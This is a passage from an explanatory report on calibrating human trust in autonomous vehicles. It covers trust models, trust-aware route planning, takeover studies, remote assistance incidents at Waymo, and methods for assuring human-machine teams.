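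These measures can disagree without any of them being faulty. A driver might rate her trust in her car at six out of seven and never take the wheel, yet watch the road constantly. Her gaze suggests low trust, but she may trust the car and watch because the law requires it. Researchers could learn more by varying the driving conditions. If she watches more closely in fog, where the car performs worse, her gaze gives information about how well her trust matches the car's ability, which a single questionnaire at the end of the journey would miss.

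### A model of trust over time

Asking people about their trust every few seconds would disrupt their work, so Guo and Yang try to predict it from the machine's record of successes and failures. Their model represents trust after task *i* as a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, *α* and *β*, determine the shape of the curve. Roughly speaking, *α* stands for accumulated good experience and *β* for bad. The predicted trust is the average of the curve:

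*tᵢ* = *αᵢ* / (*αᵢ* + *βᵢ*)

Each success adds a weight *s* to *α*, and each failure adds a weight *f* to *β*. Suppose the dispatcher begins with *α* = 4 and *β* = 2, and gives a success a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 4:

| What she sees | *α* | *β* | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Four successes | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Sixteen more successes | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |

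One failure lowers her trust by more than the four successes raised it, and it takes sixteen more successes to restore it. This fits earlier findings that failures usually affect trust more than successes do. However, part of the effect comes from the arithmetic and would occur without any special sensitivity to failure. When trust is 0.80, with *α* = 8 and *β* = 2, even a failure with a weight of 1 lowers it four times as much as a success raises it.

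Trust also becomes steadier with experience. If the dispatcher had reached 0.80 through a much longer history, with *α* = 80 and *β* = 20, the same failure would lower her trust only to 0.77. If the machine succeeds with a constant probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

With equal weights, this equals *r*, so a truck that is right 90% of the time ends up with trust of 0.90. With the dispatcher's weights, trust settles at 0.69. That doesn't prove that she trusts the truck too little, because a trust rating isn't an estimate of probability. She may give failures more weight because their consequences are more serious.

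The model can also quantify the F-16 pilot's remark that one needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn off their collision avoidance system. If a pilot began with *α* = 98 and *β* = 2, and switched the system off when trust fell below 0.5, one needless pull-up would have to count more than 96 times as much as one success. The remark is an opinion, not a record of what pilots did.

### Fitting the model to real people

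Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who supervised four simulated drones and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Guo and Yang estimated each person's starting values of *α* and *β* and the two weights from that person's first ten ratings and what they had learned from the other 38 people. After that, the model received one new rating every ten trials and predicted the ones in between.

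Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older models, because Guo and Yang changed them to use only the machine's record. One of those models, Optimo, normally also uses the person's behaviour, such as when she intervenes. More frequent ratings reduced the new model's error, from 0.085 with a rating every 25 trials to 0.059 with one every two.

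The researchers sorted the participants into three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicted, "oscillators" changed it sharply, and "disbelievers" kept it very low throughout. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same groups when people made a series of connected decisions with a robot. Chung and Yang also found them with their less reliable detector.

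This is encouraging, but Yang was an author of all three studies, so replications by unconnected teams would be stronger evidence. The sorting method also divides people into groups even if their trust varies continuously. Other researchers, using different measurements, have described two groups instead of three.

It is even less clear that a personality test could identify a person's group in advance. Bhat and colleagues found that disbelievers were less extroverted and less agreeable, and expected less of the robot. Chung and Yang linked disbelief to neuroticism and low expectations of performance, so the studies agree mainly on expectations. Chung and Yang's method predicted a person's group correctly 70% of the time, which is no better than always guessing the largest of the three groups (they had 91, 25 and 14 members). To help oscillators or disbelievers, a designer needs to know how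 many of them the method correctly identifies.

A more serious limitation for higher-order decisions is that the model assumes the person learns immediately whether the machine succeeded. A drone operator in an experiment gets that feedback, but a dispatcher may never find out whether a truck should have waited at a bridge or taken the detour. If the truck crosses safely by luck, she may count the decision as a success and trust the vehicle more when she should trust it less.

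The model also uses a single level of trust for every situation. Suppose she starts with *α* = 4 and *β* = 2, sees 194 good decisions on dry roads, and then sees the truck drive into a flood. With a failure weight of 4, her predicted trust falls from 0.99 to 0.97, on motorways as well as at rivers. Keeping separate values of *α* and *β* for rivers would leave her predicted trust at 0.99 on dry roads and lower it to 0.40 at rivers. Somebody would still have to decide which situations belong together, such as whether a flooded underpass counts as a river.

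### A route planner that allows for the passenger's trust

A vehicle could use predictions of trust when it chooses a route. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner for a car whose passenger can take the wheel. The planner uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the passenger's trust.

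At each step, the planner knows the car's position, the kind of incident ahead, and how likely the car is to handle it safely. It estimates the passenger's trust and the chance that she will take over, then chooses the next stretch of road. The result changes her trust, which affects what she is likely to do at the next incident. The planner looks for the route with the highest expected total reward:

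| | Pedestrian crossing | Obstacle in lane | Oncoming truck in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car succeeds | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Car fails | −9 | −6 | 0 |
| Passenger drives | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An empty stretch of road earns five points.

The prediction of takeovers uses the same rewards. Let *b* be the passenger's belief that the car will succeed, which rises with her trust. The planner first calculates the reward she expects if she leaves the car alone:

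*x* = *b* × (reward for success) + (1 − *b*) × (reward for failure)

The probability that the passenger doesn't take over is then 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). For a pedestrian crossing, a passenger who is 90% sure of the car has a 14% chance of taking over. That chance rises to 50% if she is 75% sure of the car, and to 95% if she is 50% sure.

To fit the model, the team showed driving videos to 100 people online. Each person saw nine incidents, three of each kind, and decided each time whether to take over. After seeing what followed, they answered four questions about their trust. Trust tended to rise when people let the car drive and to stay level or fall when they took over. A takeover model that included trust fitted their decisions better than one without it.

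The two planners chose routes with the same incidents in a different order. The planner that allowed for trust sent the car past the oncoming truck first, then along an empty road, around the obstacle, and finally to the pedestrian. The planner that ignored trust put the pedestrian first and the oncoming truck last. Twenty-two people rode in a driving simulator, eleven on each route. Those on the trust-based route took over less often, earned significantly higher rewards, and generally gave more positive answers afterwards.

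The experiment supports the idea that an easy start can make people more willing to rely on a car. It provides less evidence about calibration because the simulated car handled every incident safely, which made complete trust correct and every takeover unnecessary. The online study also contained no crashes or near-crashes, since ethical rules prevented the team from showing them. The planner therefore had no data on how trust falls after a serious failure.

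The model also made a poor prediction about the oncoming truck. With the rewards above, it predicted that even a passenger who was certain of the car would have a 27% chance of taking over, but none of the 22 people did. If the prediction had been right, that would happen in about one in a thousand experiments.

The rewards would be dangerous in a real car. Leaving the car in control as it approaches a pedestrian earns 3 points if the car succeeds and loses 9 if it fails, while a takeover earns nothing. The planner will therefore leave the car in control whenever the car succeeds more than 75% of the time, even if it fails to deal safely with one pedestrian in five. The team chose the values to illustrate the method, but anyone using it on the road would have to set the penalties far higher and reward takeovers that prevent crashes.

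Sheng and colleagues also had the planner weigh trust against distance. The shortest route differed from the one that produced the highest trust at the destination, and giving both goals equal weight produced a third route. A planner should probably aim to reduce the gap between the passenger's trust and the car's ability on the road ahead, rather than maximise trust. Such a planner might warn the passenger before a road that the car handles badly, or choose another route, even if the warning lowered her trust.

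### Which explanations help people judge the vehicle?

Designers can also try to improve trust by showing people more of what the vehicle is doing. This is the purpose of transparency, which concerns how well an interface lets a person understand the vehicle's intentions, reasoning and expected results. A widely used model of transparency, based on research into situation awareness, divides the information into three levels. For the truck at the flooded bridge, the levels might look like this:

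| Level | Type of information | Message to the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intention | "Taking the detour to the high bridge." |
| 2 | Beliefs and constraints | "Water on the low bridge until about 13:00. Detour road open. Weight limit unknown." |
| 3 | Prediction | "Arrival at 13:15 with 10 litres of fuel. More than five litres over budget would use up the reserve." |

The second message is the most useful because it identifies information the truck lacks, so the dispatcher can look up the weight limit before the truck sets off. A message that only indicated confidence in the route would give her no reason to check the limit.

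*Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people managed several uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent. Information about the agent's awareness, understanding and predictions helped people calibrate their trust without increasing their workload. The workload finding matters because a display that takes too long to read could leave a supervisor worse off than having no display.

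In US Army research, people supervised a simulated convoy with help from RoboLeader, software that recommended route changes. A middle level of explanation worked best. People accepted fewer bad recommendations when they could see the reason for each one. The benefit faded when the display also gave the age of the report behind the recommendation. The age is relevant, but people had to work out for themselves how much an old report should count. A display could instead show what the age means in practice, such as "this report is six hours old and the river has risen since".

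A car's explanations can also be wrong. In his dissertation, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman (2025) found that the effect of these errors on riders depends on the driving context. Tests of an explanation system in light traffic may therefore be a poor guide to how people will react to its mistakes near a school.

Telling people about a vehicle's limits before they use it can help match their trust to its ability. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites evidence that small errors usually lower trust, but have much less effect on people who already know what the system can't do. A dispatcher who knows that the truck misjudges water in low sun has no new reason to distrust it when it does so at sunset, but the same mistake at noon should worry her more than before, because the known limit doesn't explain it.

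### Repairing trust after a mistake

A vehicle that has made a mistake can apologise or explain what went wrong. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment by Robinette, Howard and Wagner in which a robot guided people to a meeting room in a virtual building. When the robot took wrong turns, people tended not to trust it. An emergency then began, and they had to decide whether to follow the robot to an exit.

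An apology or explanation given immediately after the wrong turns made no difference to trust, but the same words given just before people chose an exit restored it completely. The effect of the earlier message may have worn off by then, or people may pay attention to such a message only when they have a choice to make.

This result is worrying for safety because the robot's words changed how much people relied on it, even though it had not become better at finding its way. If the truck apologizes after driving into a flood, the apology should not affect whether the dispatcher lets it cross the next river, but a message that engineers have replaced the faulty water sensor should have some effect, provided they have done so and tested the new one. Designers could judge a repair message by whether it helps people distinguish a corrected fault from one that remains, rather than by how much trust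 it restores.

### Can trust be part of certification?

Lyons and colleagues propose making trust part of how authorities approve autonomous systems. They would use transparency to verify that a system is trustworthy, and training in varied scenarios to validate the operator's trust in it. They group the information by the system's intentions, surroundings, task, reasoning and teamwork.

Designers, testers and users need different things under each heading. For the truck's surroundings, a designer has to show that the water sensor is accurate over a representative part of its range. A tester should be able to trace a change in the sensor's reading to a change in the river. The dispatcher needs to understand how darkness or fog affects the truck's judgement.

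Training begins with simple scenarios and plenty of help, which instructors withdraw as trainees improve. The scenarios include poor communications, conflicting goals and bad sensor data, so that trainees see the system fail as well as succeed. An instructor might pause a flood scenario, point out that the truck's depth reading conflicts with the camera image, and ask the trainee what she would do. In a later scenario, she would have to notice the conflict herself.

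An obvious objection is that trust is not evidence of safety. The crew of the Royal Majesty trusted their navigation system, and the ship ran aground. An operator can finish training very confident in a truck that has a rare and deadly fault, because the fault never appeared during training. Lyons and colleagues' definition supports the objection, since it describes trust as a willingness to accept risk, while tests aim to remove risk.

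Lyons and colleagues would keep the existing requirements for software, but they also suggest that their approach could reduce the burden of current verification and certification. Transparency might do that if it helps testers find faults sooner. It would help less with a neural network whose stated reasons have little influence on its actions, and they acknowledge that the most promising kinds of AI are the hardest to understand. Operators' high trust in a vehicle, by contrast, gives an authority no reason to require fewer tests.

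Trust still matters to an authority when people can switch a safety system off, as F-16 pilots can with their collision avoidance system. Flight tests can show that the system pulls the aircraft up in time, but the authority needs evidence about pilots to know whether squadrons will use it.

The scenario training could also produce evidence of safety if testers recorded what operators do as well as how much they trust the vehicle. Suppose a dispatcher faces 30 scenarios in which the truck makes a bad decision, and she stops it every time. By the zero-failure calculation, testers can be 95% confident that she would miss fewer than one in ten such decisions. If the truck makes a bad decision at one river crossing in 1,000, then a bad decision would go unstopped at no more than one crossing in 10,000. Testers would also have to count how often she stops good decisions, because a dispatcher who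 stopped every truck would catch every bad decision too.

That estimate depends on her being as alert at work as she was in training. If half the training scenarios contain a bad decision, she will expect one at any moment. In service, with four river crossings a day, she would see one about every eight months, and by then she may have stopped looking closely. Testers could make the test more realistic by mixing the 30 bad decisions with several hundred normal ones, but matching the real rate would take 30,000 crossings, far more than any dispatcher could sit through.

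## How decisions pass between vehicle and human

A decision can pass from a vehicle to a human in two ways. In a takeover, the human takes command, either because the vehicle has requested it or because she has noticed that something is wrong. This works only if she is ready to take over. In remote assistance, the vehicle stays in command and requests information or advice from someone elsewhere, whose answer must be right and arrive in time.

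### Taking over at short notice

Drivers who steer and brake have to keep track of the traffic around them. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) explain in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that drivers who only watch the car drive become less vigilant and slower to react because they have much less mental work to do. They may also feel less responsible for what the car does, although the law still holds them to account. When they have to take over, they must first find out where the other vehicles are.

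Suppose a car on a motorway is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) when it detects a barrier across its lane 150 metres ahead and warns the driver. At that speed, the warning comes five seconds before the car would reach the barrier; the operator in the 2018 Uber crash had a fifth of a second. If the driver needs three seconds to look up and take the controls, she has 60 metres left. She needs 64 metres to stop when braking at seven metres per second squared, so she reaches the barrier at about 17 mph. If she had already been driving, she might have braked after one second and stopped with more than 50 metres to spare.

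Researchers usually measure takeover time from the warning to the driver's first braking or steering. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations, and more slowly if they had been holding a device or doing something that kept their eyes off the road. Takeover time doesn't show whether the driver understood the situation when she took control.

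George and colleagues studied automation failures that come without warning, using 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. The car overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at 50 km/h, and once in every automated run it steered towards a motorcyclist. In one mode, traded control, the automation steered until the driver turned the wheel with enough force, then stopped steering until the driver relaxed their grip. In the other, haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both steered all the time, and the driver could feel through the wheel which way the automation was steering.

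Drivers under shared control reacted faster, used less force, and stayed further from a collision. Some of this may have been reflex, because a driver who is already steering can resist a sudden turn before she understands it. That reflex helps her avoid a motorcyclist, but not decide whether a stopped bus is loading children.

Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what the team expected. A designer who compared takeover systems by how much control people felt could therefore choose a more dangerous one. The participants knew that the automation might fail, and it failed in all eight automated runs, so they were probably more alert than someone whose car has driven well for months. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary because the participants were few and similar to one another.

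Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, compared failures with and without a warning. In their simulator, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and in half of the runs the driver received a message to brake. The team obtained valid data from 50 of 72 volunteers. Before the runs, 90% of those 50 agreed at least slightly that they could resume control if necessary. Their trust in automated driving fell after the failures, and whether they received a warning affected their trust during the runs more than the amount of traffic did. These results come from questionnaires, so they don't show who took over in time.

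The message in that study named the right action. A car that hands over because it can't interpret a police officer's gestures can't do that, but it can give the driver more time by stopping first. A truck at a flooded bridge can park and give its dispatcher ten minutes to study the picture. A car in the fast lane of a motorway can't stop and wait, so an unprepared human is a poor fallback there.

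### What remote assistants may do

A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel can't hand over to a driver, so it asks for help by radio. In February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how they use their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. The other companies' letters describe similar jobs, but the limits of the human's authority differ:

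| Company | What its remote staff may do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give a truck information or advice |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own proposals |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a specialist team can also prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Change the car's path; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph |

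Waymo reports that it has never used the creeping function outside training. Tesla's staff can take direct control only when the car is stopped or almost stopped. These limits make physical harm less likely, but a person can still cause a wrong decision without steering the car.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. In its letter, Waymo argues that the number of requests its cars make is a poor measure of their ability, because the cars resolve the vast majority before anyone answers. That objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the number of answers that change what a car does, or to the share of those answers that are wrong. Markey also asked for the proportion of sessions that changed the vehicle's plan, and the companies withheld that too.

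Markey's staff also criticise the transmission delay, which averages from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds each way, depending on the company. They cite research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledge that no study or standard sets a limit for remote advice. For a stopped car, the important delay is the total time between the picture and the answer, which Waymo says is a matter of seconds on average. A quarter of a second in the network adds little to that. But a child can walk across a traffic lane in five seconds, so the car must check the scene again before it acts on the answer.

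Fatigue could matter more than network delay. Aurora's specialists work twelve-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company gives an error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether specialists' answers get worse towards the end of a long shift.

Senator Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). He is concerned partly because every company promised that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. That promise is credible when a remote helper suggests a path, because the car can use its own sensors to check for obstacles, but much less credible when the helper answers a question of fact, because the car may have requested help precisely because its sensors didn't settle the matter.

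### One wrong answer in Austin

The wrongful pass in Austin on 12 January 2026 came a month after Waymo's school-bus recall. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, according to NTSB investigators, who cite video evidence.

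The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove on, followed by another car. There was no crash.

A foreign driving licence or a long-distance connection is unlikely to explain this error, though either might contribute to others. Markey's staff ask whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection had made the picture out of date. Only half of Waymo's assistants work in the United States, and those in the Philippines need only a local licence. But this assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres.

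NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. Even so, the exchange can be divided into four parts, each of which suggests a different repair:

| Part | What went wrong | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | It stopped correctly but set off while the stop arms were still out | Check the arms again before moving |
| Human | The assistant gave a false answer | Provide a clearer picture, more time, or a "can't tell" button |
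| Question | "No" could mean "not a school bus" or "signals off" | Ask about the bus and its signals separately |
| Procedure | One person's answer was enough to release the car | Require a second opinion, or wait for the bus to leave |

The repair to the procedure may be the most valuable because one possible mistake is much more harmful than the other. A wrong "no" can put a child in front of a moving car, while a wrong "yes" delays an empty car by a minute or two. A single "yes" could reasonably be enough to keep the car in place, but a "no" should require stronger evidence.

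### The team's error rate

A vehicle that rarely makes mistakes by itself can belong to a team that makes them more often. Suppose a fleet meets *N* school buses with their signals on and asks about *Q* of them. If the humans wrongly release the car in a fraction *h* of their answers, and the car makes the same mistake in a fraction *v* of the cases it handles alone, the expected number of wrongful passes is

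*E* = *Qh* + (*N* − *Q*)*v*

If cars refer 500 of 10,000 encounters to humans, and the humans answer 1% of them wrongly, the humans cause five wrongful passes. If the cars decide the other 9,500 themselves and are wrong in 0.01% of them, they cause about one. Humans would then cause about five of the six errors while handling a twentieth of the encounters. Halving the human error rate would prevent two or three errors, whereas making the cars perfect in the cases they handle alone would prevent only about one.

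Measuring the human share also takes far fewer trials. By the zero-failure calculation, about 300 correct answers in a row would show with 95% confidence that humans err less than 1% of the time. The cars' rate of one in 10,000 would need 30,000 faultless encounters.

Asking a human still reduces errors, but only where the car's own error rate is higher than the human's. If the cars would have got 10% of the 500 difficult cases wrong by themselves, asking has reduced 50 errors to five. Waymo says in its letter that its cars ask for more context even when they could proceed confidently, and calls this a helpful safety redundancy. For a scene that the car would judge correctly 99.9% of the time, relying instead on a person who is right 99% of the time makes an error ten times as likely.

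The car could instead check the human's answer against its own cameras, like the run-time monitor suggested earlier, and move only if both it and the human judge that the signals are off. If the human is wrong in 1% of the 500 difficult cases and the car in 10%, the joint error rate would be 0.1%, or one wrongful pass in 1,000 questions.

### When the same cue misleads both

As with paired sensors, that joint error rate holds only if the mistakes are independent. They may not be, because the assistant usually judges the scene from the car's own cameras. If dirt on the lens or a badly timed image hides a flashing light, both the assistant and the car miss it. If the same flaw causes all the human errors in the 500 cases and the car always makes the same errors, requiring the two to agree prevents none of the five wrongful passes.

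The traffic in Austin may have been another shared cue. Four cars had passed the bus by the time the assistant answered, which could suggest to a person glancing at the scene that those drivers had seen no signals. Software that learns from other vehicles' behaviour could make the same inference. The car was also heading east on a clear January morning, when low sun can wash out a camera image. NTSB doesn't report that either the traffic or the sun affected the answer, so both are hypotheses for testers to examine.

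The wording of the car's question can also pass its mistake on to the assistant. "Is it safe to pass this parked bus?" encourages the assistant to accept that the bus is parked, while "What are the bus's lights and stop arms doing?" makes the assistant check. Testers could show assistants the same recorded scenes with different wordings, vary whether other cars drive past, and count the false answers. This would supply some of the missing data on simulated helpers without putting anyone near a real bus.

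To make the two judgements more independent, the assistant needs information that the car hasn't already used, such as footage from a camera on the bus, a message from the bus that its arms are out, or a timetable of school stops. More views from the same car help less, although a short video is better than a still image for deciding whether a light is flashing.

### How many assistants does a fleet need?

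If each of *N* vehicles sends *λ* questions an hour, and each question takes *t* hours to answer, answering them occupies *Nλt* assistants on average. For example, a thousand vehicles that each send one question every two hours produce 500 questions an hour. At 30 seconds a question, answering them occupies just over four assistants on average.

Four assistants would not be enough, because the questions don't arrive evenly. If questions arrive at random and answer times vary, as queueing theory usually assumes, then with five assistants 62% of the cars would wait, for an average of 36 seconds. With eight assistants, only 7% would wait, for an average of about eight seconds. A company that staffs generously for normal days could therefore have half its assistants idle at any moment.

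A citywide event can overwhelm even that reserve. If every vehicle starts sending twelve questions an hour, the fleet needs 100 assistants to keep up. Eight assistants can answer only 960 questions an hour. If vehicles stop until they get an answer, each of the thousand will drive for five minutes and then wait for nearly an hour.

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars in February 2026. If each question took 30 seconds, they could answer 8,400 questions an hour, or about one for every three miles the fleet drove. The actual rate is presumably far lower, but it can't be worked out from staff numbers. Some assistants are certified only for certain tasks, so a company can run short of assistants for one task while others sit idle.

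### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Some Waymo cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking and failed to cross junctions, while others stopped in the middle of them, forcing drivers to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

The cars' software already had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may occasionally also ask a human to confirm its choice. The power failure caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and the delayed answers contributed to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. Waymo eventually paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

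Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This shows that the rule often worked, but the company doesn't say how many crossings the cars attempted or how long they waited. The total would include a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes before crossing.

Each request may have been sensible by itself. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power failures. Tests of one car or a small fleet would have missed the problem because it arose from many cars sending requests at once. To find it beforehand, testers would have had to simulate the number of cars, the number of assistants and a failure that affected them all.

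Hiring a hundred spare assistants for such a day would be expensive and perhaps unnecessary. Thousands of questions had much the same answer, so one person who knew about the power failure could have answered many of them with a single message to the fleet. Waymo's software updates follow this idea by giving the cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively.

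The repair moves some decisions back from humans to vehicles, so the vehicles must be good enough to make them. A power cut explains why a signal is dark, but not whether a particular driver will take turns. Police officers were also directing traffic at some junctions, and a car that applied the four-way rule there might ignore their instructions. If a car handles ordinary dark junctions with fewer errors than a hurried assistant would, it should ask about dark junctions only when an officer is present.

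### Finding weak exchanges early

Engineers can look for failures like these before anyone builds the interface. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, start with a diagram of how the human and the machine each observe, interpret, decide and act. Each arrow between the two is a point where the exchange can fail. For each arrow, analysts ask whether the message is accurate, whether it changes too readily, how it expresses uncertainty, and what happens near the edge of the operating domain. They then trace the causes and effects of each failure.

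Their example is an imaginary air traffic control system in which software recommends where to fit an emergency landing into the queue. If the recommendation takes the controller too long to understand, she may ignore it, and after several such experiences she may stop reading recommendations altogether. Or she may accept it without understanding it. The cause might be that the software rearranges the whole queue whenever one input changes slightly, in which case simplifying the display would treat only the symptom.

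Analysts applying the method to the Austin exchange would examine the picture and question sent to the assistant and the answer that came back. They would probably have found that "No" had two meanings. However, Larwood and colleagues give a worked example, not a trial, so there is no evidence yet of how many real faults the method finds or misses. It also depends on analysts thinking of the right failures.

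Human reliability analysis estimates how often people make errors in a task under normal conditions, then adjusts the figure for influences such as time pressure, workload and poor displays. Correa-Jullian and colleagues propose adding trust to these influences. Suppose that during a power failure the cars request help with 2,000 of 10,000 encounters instead of 500, and that haste triples the assistants' error rate from 1% to 3%. The expected number of human errors rises from five to 60. This result depends on the factor of three, and a company would need records of its own assistants working under pressure to estimate that factor.

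### Proofs about the exchange

Model checkers can examine a whole human-machine team if engineers describe the human's part as well as the machine's. *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Davis) describes a NASA project in which Collins Aerospace did this for a pilot and an autonomous co-pilot. The researchers studied an unreliable sensor and an aborted landing, and ran the co-pilot in a flight simulator with a model of a tilt-rotor aircraft.

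Each member of the team has a contract that states what it will do if certain assumptions hold. The pilot's contract might be that she responds to a warning within five seconds if the display is working. A tool then checks whether the contracts together guarantee a safe flight. Nobody can prove that a pilot will keep her contract, so the engineers also examined what happens when she breaks it, such as by responding late. Separately, they translated the co-pilot's program into a form that a model checker could read and proved that the program met its requirements.

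In the school bus case, the assistant's contract would be to answer correctly. Under that assumption, the car never passes the bus while its signals are on. If the engineers allowed one wrong answer, the checker would immediately produce a counterexample much like the events in Austin. The checker couldn't predict how often assistants err, but it would show that a single error is enough for the car to pass while the signals are on, which is a good reason to add another safeguard.

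Collins Aerospace also had the co-pilot learn how early a particular pilot wanted a warning about a doubtful sensor, and the team proved that the resulting system still met every requirement. This is encouraging for systems that adapt to their users, but the co-pilot learned only one threshold, which is a far simpler task than training a neural network to drive.

### Limits on what each side may decide alone

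A vehicle needs a clear rule about which decisions it must refer to a human. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) uses the term "authorised power" for the actions that one part of a system may take without approval from the part above it. Any other action is forbidden without that approval. The parts form a hierarchy with one human at the top, and an inquiry must be able to trace every action to an identifiable person or post in the organisation that uses or supplies the system.

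The truck with the medical supplies might have authority to wait up to two hours or take any detour that engineers have surveyed. It would need the dispatcher's approval to use an unsurveyed road, give up the delivery or enter water. These limits are easy to check because they refer to actions. A rule such as "ask when uncertain" depends on the truck detecting its own uncertainty, and a truck that mistakes a flood for wet asphalt would not ask.

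Every limit on what the truck may decide also creates questions for the dispatcher, so the designer has to consider staffing. If the truck must refer every wet road to the dispatcher, she will have too little time for the flooded ones. If she doesn't answer, the truck needs a default within its own authority. Aurora's trucks, for example, would perform a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

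The human's authority also needs limits. The Waymo car in Austin did refer its question to a human, but the failure occurred because a single answer was enough to decide what the car did. A company could authorise any assistant to keep a car stopped but require two to agree before sending it past a possible school bus. Waymo already reserves more complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, for a specially trained team in the United States.

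### Adjusting the level of automation to the person

Fixed limits are the same for an alert driver and a drowsy one. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) propose a way to design automation that adjusts to how alert the driver is. A system that detects inattention early may only need to alert the driver, but it has to brake if she doesn't respond.

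One method begins with ACT-R, a program that simulates human perception, thought and action in steps of about 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm tests the simulated driver with many sequences of events and builds a much simpler model of its responses, with a limited number of states. A second program then treats driving as a game, which the automation wins if it has a safe response to everything the modelled driver and the surroundings might do. If it can't win, engineers either refine the driver model or give the automation more powers, such as emergency braking.

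The guarantee holds only if the real person behaves as the model allows. If the model assumes that every driver responds to an alert within four seconds, a strategy that relies on this will fail with a driver who has fallen asleep. The vehicle could instead alert the driver and then brake by itself while there is still room to stop. This strategy doesn't need the four-second assumption, though it may brake for some drivers who were about to respond.

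Hajnorouzi and colleagues check the finished strategy against the full simulation and propose feeding any failures back into the simpler model. They had not yet used this feedback loop in their case study of a simplified driving scenario. Their work shows that such a controller can be computed, but they simulated the driver throughout, so it provides no evidence about real drivers.

### Testing the vehicle and the human as one system

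Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI researchers should evaluate teams of humans and machines instead of concentrating on machines that work alone. One of their reasons is that a more accurate machine can make a team worse if people find its errors harder to predict. They accept that a self-driving car needs thorough testing by itself, but point out that it operates among human drivers and fleet staff, and sometimes hands control to a person.

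Koopman (2026) similarly argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the robotaxi and its remote assistant must be acceptably safe in combination. Waymo's crash statistics already measure this in one respect, because the cars had access to assistants during the miles counted. But injury statistics provide little information about a single kind of decision, such as when to pass a school bus.

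Kulveit and colleagues suggest that engineers test the machine first alone, then with a simulated human, and finally with real people before deployment. Tests with real people are slow and expensive, but simulated humans tend to underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. Testers can use a simulated assistant to find out whether a car can cope with a late or wrong answer, but they need human assistants to learn how often such answers occur.

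Remote assistance suits that last tier unusually well, because assistants already answer short questions on a screen throughout their shifts. A company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the normal queue without telling assistants which are recordings. At 30 seconds each, 300 scenes of buses with active signals would take two and a half hours of work, spread over several weeks and many assistants. The company could then see whether errors increase late in a shift, when the queue is long, or after several cars have driven past the bus. To avoid delaying real vehicles, it would have to stop inserting recordings when the queue grew, so it would need a separate exercise to test how assistants perform on a day like 20 December.

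## Assurance cases, approval and checks after release

Simulation, proof, run-time monitors and trained supervisors each provide part of the evidence that a vehicle makes good enough decisions. Somebody has to judge whether the combined evidence is sufficient. Engineers usually set out that judgement in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

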